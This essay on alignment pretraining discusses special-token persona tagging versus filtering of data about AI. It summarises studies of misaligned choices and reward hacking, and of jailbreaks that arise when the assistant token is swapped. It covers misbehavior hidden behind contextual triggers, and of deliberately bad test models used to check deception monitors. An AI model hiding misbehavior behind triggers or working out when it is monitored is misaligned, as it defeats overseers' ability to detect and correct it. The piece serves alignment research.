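Some researchers worry that stories and articles about malicious AI could teach a model to behave maliciously. Alex Turner set out this concern in the post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. Their ordinary base model preferred the misaligned action 45% of the time, while a model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI preferred it 9% of the time. The team had also removed most other writing about AI from the second model's training data, so the 9% reflects both changes.

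A commenter on the forum post that presented the paper doubted that developers should remove such writing, because it includes most of what people have written about whether an AI's action is good or bad. A model that has never read about reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) might draw worse conclusions about itself when training rewards it for doing this.

A co-author of the paper replied that the team didn't expect to recommend removing text about AI from the training data, because a model trained without it would understand AI poorly and be less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers. The co-author hoped that special-token training could make removal unnecessary. In theory, a developer could keep the text and give the assistant a persona unrelated to the AI systems it describes, represented by a new token that appears only in good contexts.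 The co-author also suggested training on tens of thousands of examples in which the persona is rewarded for hacking a task but otherwise remains good.

The commenter agreed that this should be possible in theory, but expected the model's behavior to depend heavily on the rest of its training data. They would rather build on good examples of AI already in that data.

The team had tried a simple version in which they introduced a new token as a character's name during midtraining, a short stage near the end of pretraining, and mentioned it only in positive fictional stories. Telling the model that it was this character reduced misaligned choices somewhat, but less than the documents about well-behaved AI did. The author attributed this to the long stories containing perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave.

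The token in this proposal marks the character that the developer wants and leaves the bad text unmarked, so there is no bad tag to flip. The character could still disappear if the operator leaves the token out, or it could turn into its opposite. A commenter on Turner's post worried that an explicit persona might strengthen the Waluigi effect, a conjectured tendency for teaching a model a character to also make the character's opposite easier to call up. A jailbreak could then bring out all the bad behaviors at once. The commenter added that the effect might be negligible.

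### Results since the exchange

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment published since then. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they kept harmful text in the training data and used a special token to introduce the assistant's view of it.

1. Documents that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' safety classifier counted as harmful. They held 5.5% of the tokens.
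2. A language model wrote short first-person comments on all of these documents and on an equal amount of harmless text, following a written constitution of values. About 10% of all documents received a comment.
3. Each comment went into its document at a random point, after a token that stands for the assistant.
4. The model learned to predict the document and the comment, but not the assistant token itself.
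5. Later training on conversations used the same token and the same style of answer, so that the assistant would take on the persona from pretraining.

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. On two-choice moral dilemmas about AI, adding comments throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding them only in midtraining brought no improvement. In a smaller experiment, removing the harmful documents from the training objective while keeping the comments eliminated most of the gain in following the constitution. This supports the idea that a model benefits from learning the harmful text as well as the comments on it.

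The token mattered less than the author in the forum exchange had hoped. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the later conversations matched the style of the comments, and matching the token as well made little difference. But replacing the token with the ordinary word "assistant" in a finished model destroyed its resistance to jailbreaks. This happened to all the models, and those with the comments lost the most. Their choices in the dilemmas barely changed.

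A model of this kind could therefore keep its values when the token is missing and still help with a harmful request. In the forum post, Minder and his coauthors acknowledged that if unsafe personas remain in the model and are easy to reach, the quality of the good persona matters less than how firmly the assistant is tied to it. They had no good answer yet. One reader suggested monitoring the model's internal activity to detect when another persona takes over.

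The experiment also differs importantly from the proposal, in that Minder and colleagues commented on harmful web text in general, whereas the proposal concerned writing about AI. They measured values by the probability a model assigned to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse in free-form answers.

Results from larger models are less encouraging. In OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents before its reasoning training. Documents about good and bad AI had the expected opposite effects on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents. But the two versions mostly behaved alike in realistic conversations, and when acting as agents in tests, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without the documents. The documents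 came late in training and had no tags, so the results don't rule out tagging from the start. They show, however, that good scores on two-choice questions may be weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because common remedies can hide bad behavior behind contextual triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on examples with an educational framing still gave misaligned answers to some questions when the context resembled their training data. Tagging writing about misaligned AI could hide misbehavior in the same way, and the model could then pass every test that uses the good tag.

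Misuse is a minor concern with this kind of tag, because anyone who wants a chatbot to play an evil AI can ask an ordinary model to do it. The greater danger is an accident in an agent that can run code or send money, since a missing token could change its behavior. The method therefore deserves more experiments, but it isn't ready to be the main safeguard in such an agent.

### A bad model for testing safeguards

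For an internal test model, unlike most models, researchers want a bad mode that is strong and easy to trigger, so filtering out the bad training data would be counterproductive. They can use this mode to check whether a monitor catches deceit, or to study what happens inside a model that is deceiving someone.

A tag is useful here because training on bad examples doesn't reliably produce a bad model. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about misaligned AI. After ordinary safety training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without those documents. OpenAI likewise found that training on documents about bad AI sometimes led to better behavior. Researchers should therefore confirm that the bad mode misbehaves in the setting they want to test. Otherwise they may credit a monitor for the absence of bad behavior when the model never attempted any.

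A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might also overfit, learning to detect the tag instead of the deceit, and then miss deceit that arises without a tag. Testing the monitor on bad behavior provoked by ordinary prompts would reveal this.

Containment matters more as the model gets more capable. The team should choose the smallest model that shows the behavior, run it without internet access, and delete the weights afterwards so that nobody can steal them. Even with these precautions, weapons-related text is a poor choice of training data, because a test of deceit or rudeness doesn't need it.

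### Filtering the gravest text and tagging the rest

The five cases point towards a mixed policy in which the developer deletes the most dangerous knowledge and tags text that is merely unpleasant or easily misunderstood. For writing about AI, Tice and colleagues similarly suggest adding positive examples, putting existing discussions of misalignment into context, and filtering selectively. One candidate for removal is detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since it could help a model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues don't specifically recommend tags, but a tag is one way to put text into context. OpenAI mentions control sequences, paraphrasing and inoculation prompting as ways to make undesirable data useful.

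Some developers filter more than this policy calls for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered sexual and similar material out of the pretraining data and removed sensitive personal information. They added safety training afterwards and plan more targeted filters for individual harms. Deleting personal data makes sense even though most of it isn't gravely harmful, because a model loses little when a phone number is removed, and tagging the number would leave it in the weights.

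Other critics think that filtering can go too far. A commenter on Turner's post wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to align much more powerful systems, and didn't see how that AI could do so without knowing how such systems fail. Another asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception even if a developer removed every example of it from the training data. These are reasonable objections to filtering out writing about AI, but not to filtering out laboratory protocols.

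A policy that uses both methods also has the weaknesses of both. Castillo and colleagues call one weakness pre-committing, because a developer who chooses a small set of tags and later needs a different one has to start pretraining again. The developer also has to start again if they later wish they had kept or removed certain text.

There is a further problem with passages that the filter misses. Suppose dangerous passages make up a share $h$ of the data and the filter removes a fraction $r$ of them. If the remaining ones all land in a tagged class that covers a share $f$ of the text, their share of the output under the bad tag is roughly

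$$\frac{(1-r)\,h}{f}$$

This exceeds $h$, the share in an unfiltered ordinary model's output, whenever $f < 1-r$. With a filter that catches 90% and a tag on 2% of the text, the missed passages would be five times as common under the bad tag as in an unfiltered ordinary model. The model would have learned less because it saw only a tenth of the passages, so its answers might be worse. But the calculation suggests a developer should delete borderline weapons passages instead of moving them into the tagged class.

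### Different safeguards on one model

Laboratories in 2026 also offer the same model with different levels of safeguards, so that vetted customers can do things the public can't. As with conditional pretraining, everyone uses the same weights and the provider decides which capabilities each customer can use. None of the sources cited here shows that these safeguard levels depend on pretraining tags. Anthropic describes current practice as refusal training combined with classifiers that screen requests and answers.

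A customer who wants to misuse the model gains more from the bad tag than from access without a classifier, because the tag makes the model write text from the undesirable class rather than whatever it would have written anyway. A provider can also retrain a classifier when it discovers a new danger, without repeating pretraining.

Someone who steals the weights can leave out safeguards outside them, just as they can leave out tags. These safeguards also tend to block some harmless requests. A provider of a conditionally pretrained model could reduce that problem by letting vetted customers run it without the good tag while still blocking the bad tag. In the sentence-level design, this should give them roughly an ordinary model's output, which might be enough for a toxicity researcher.
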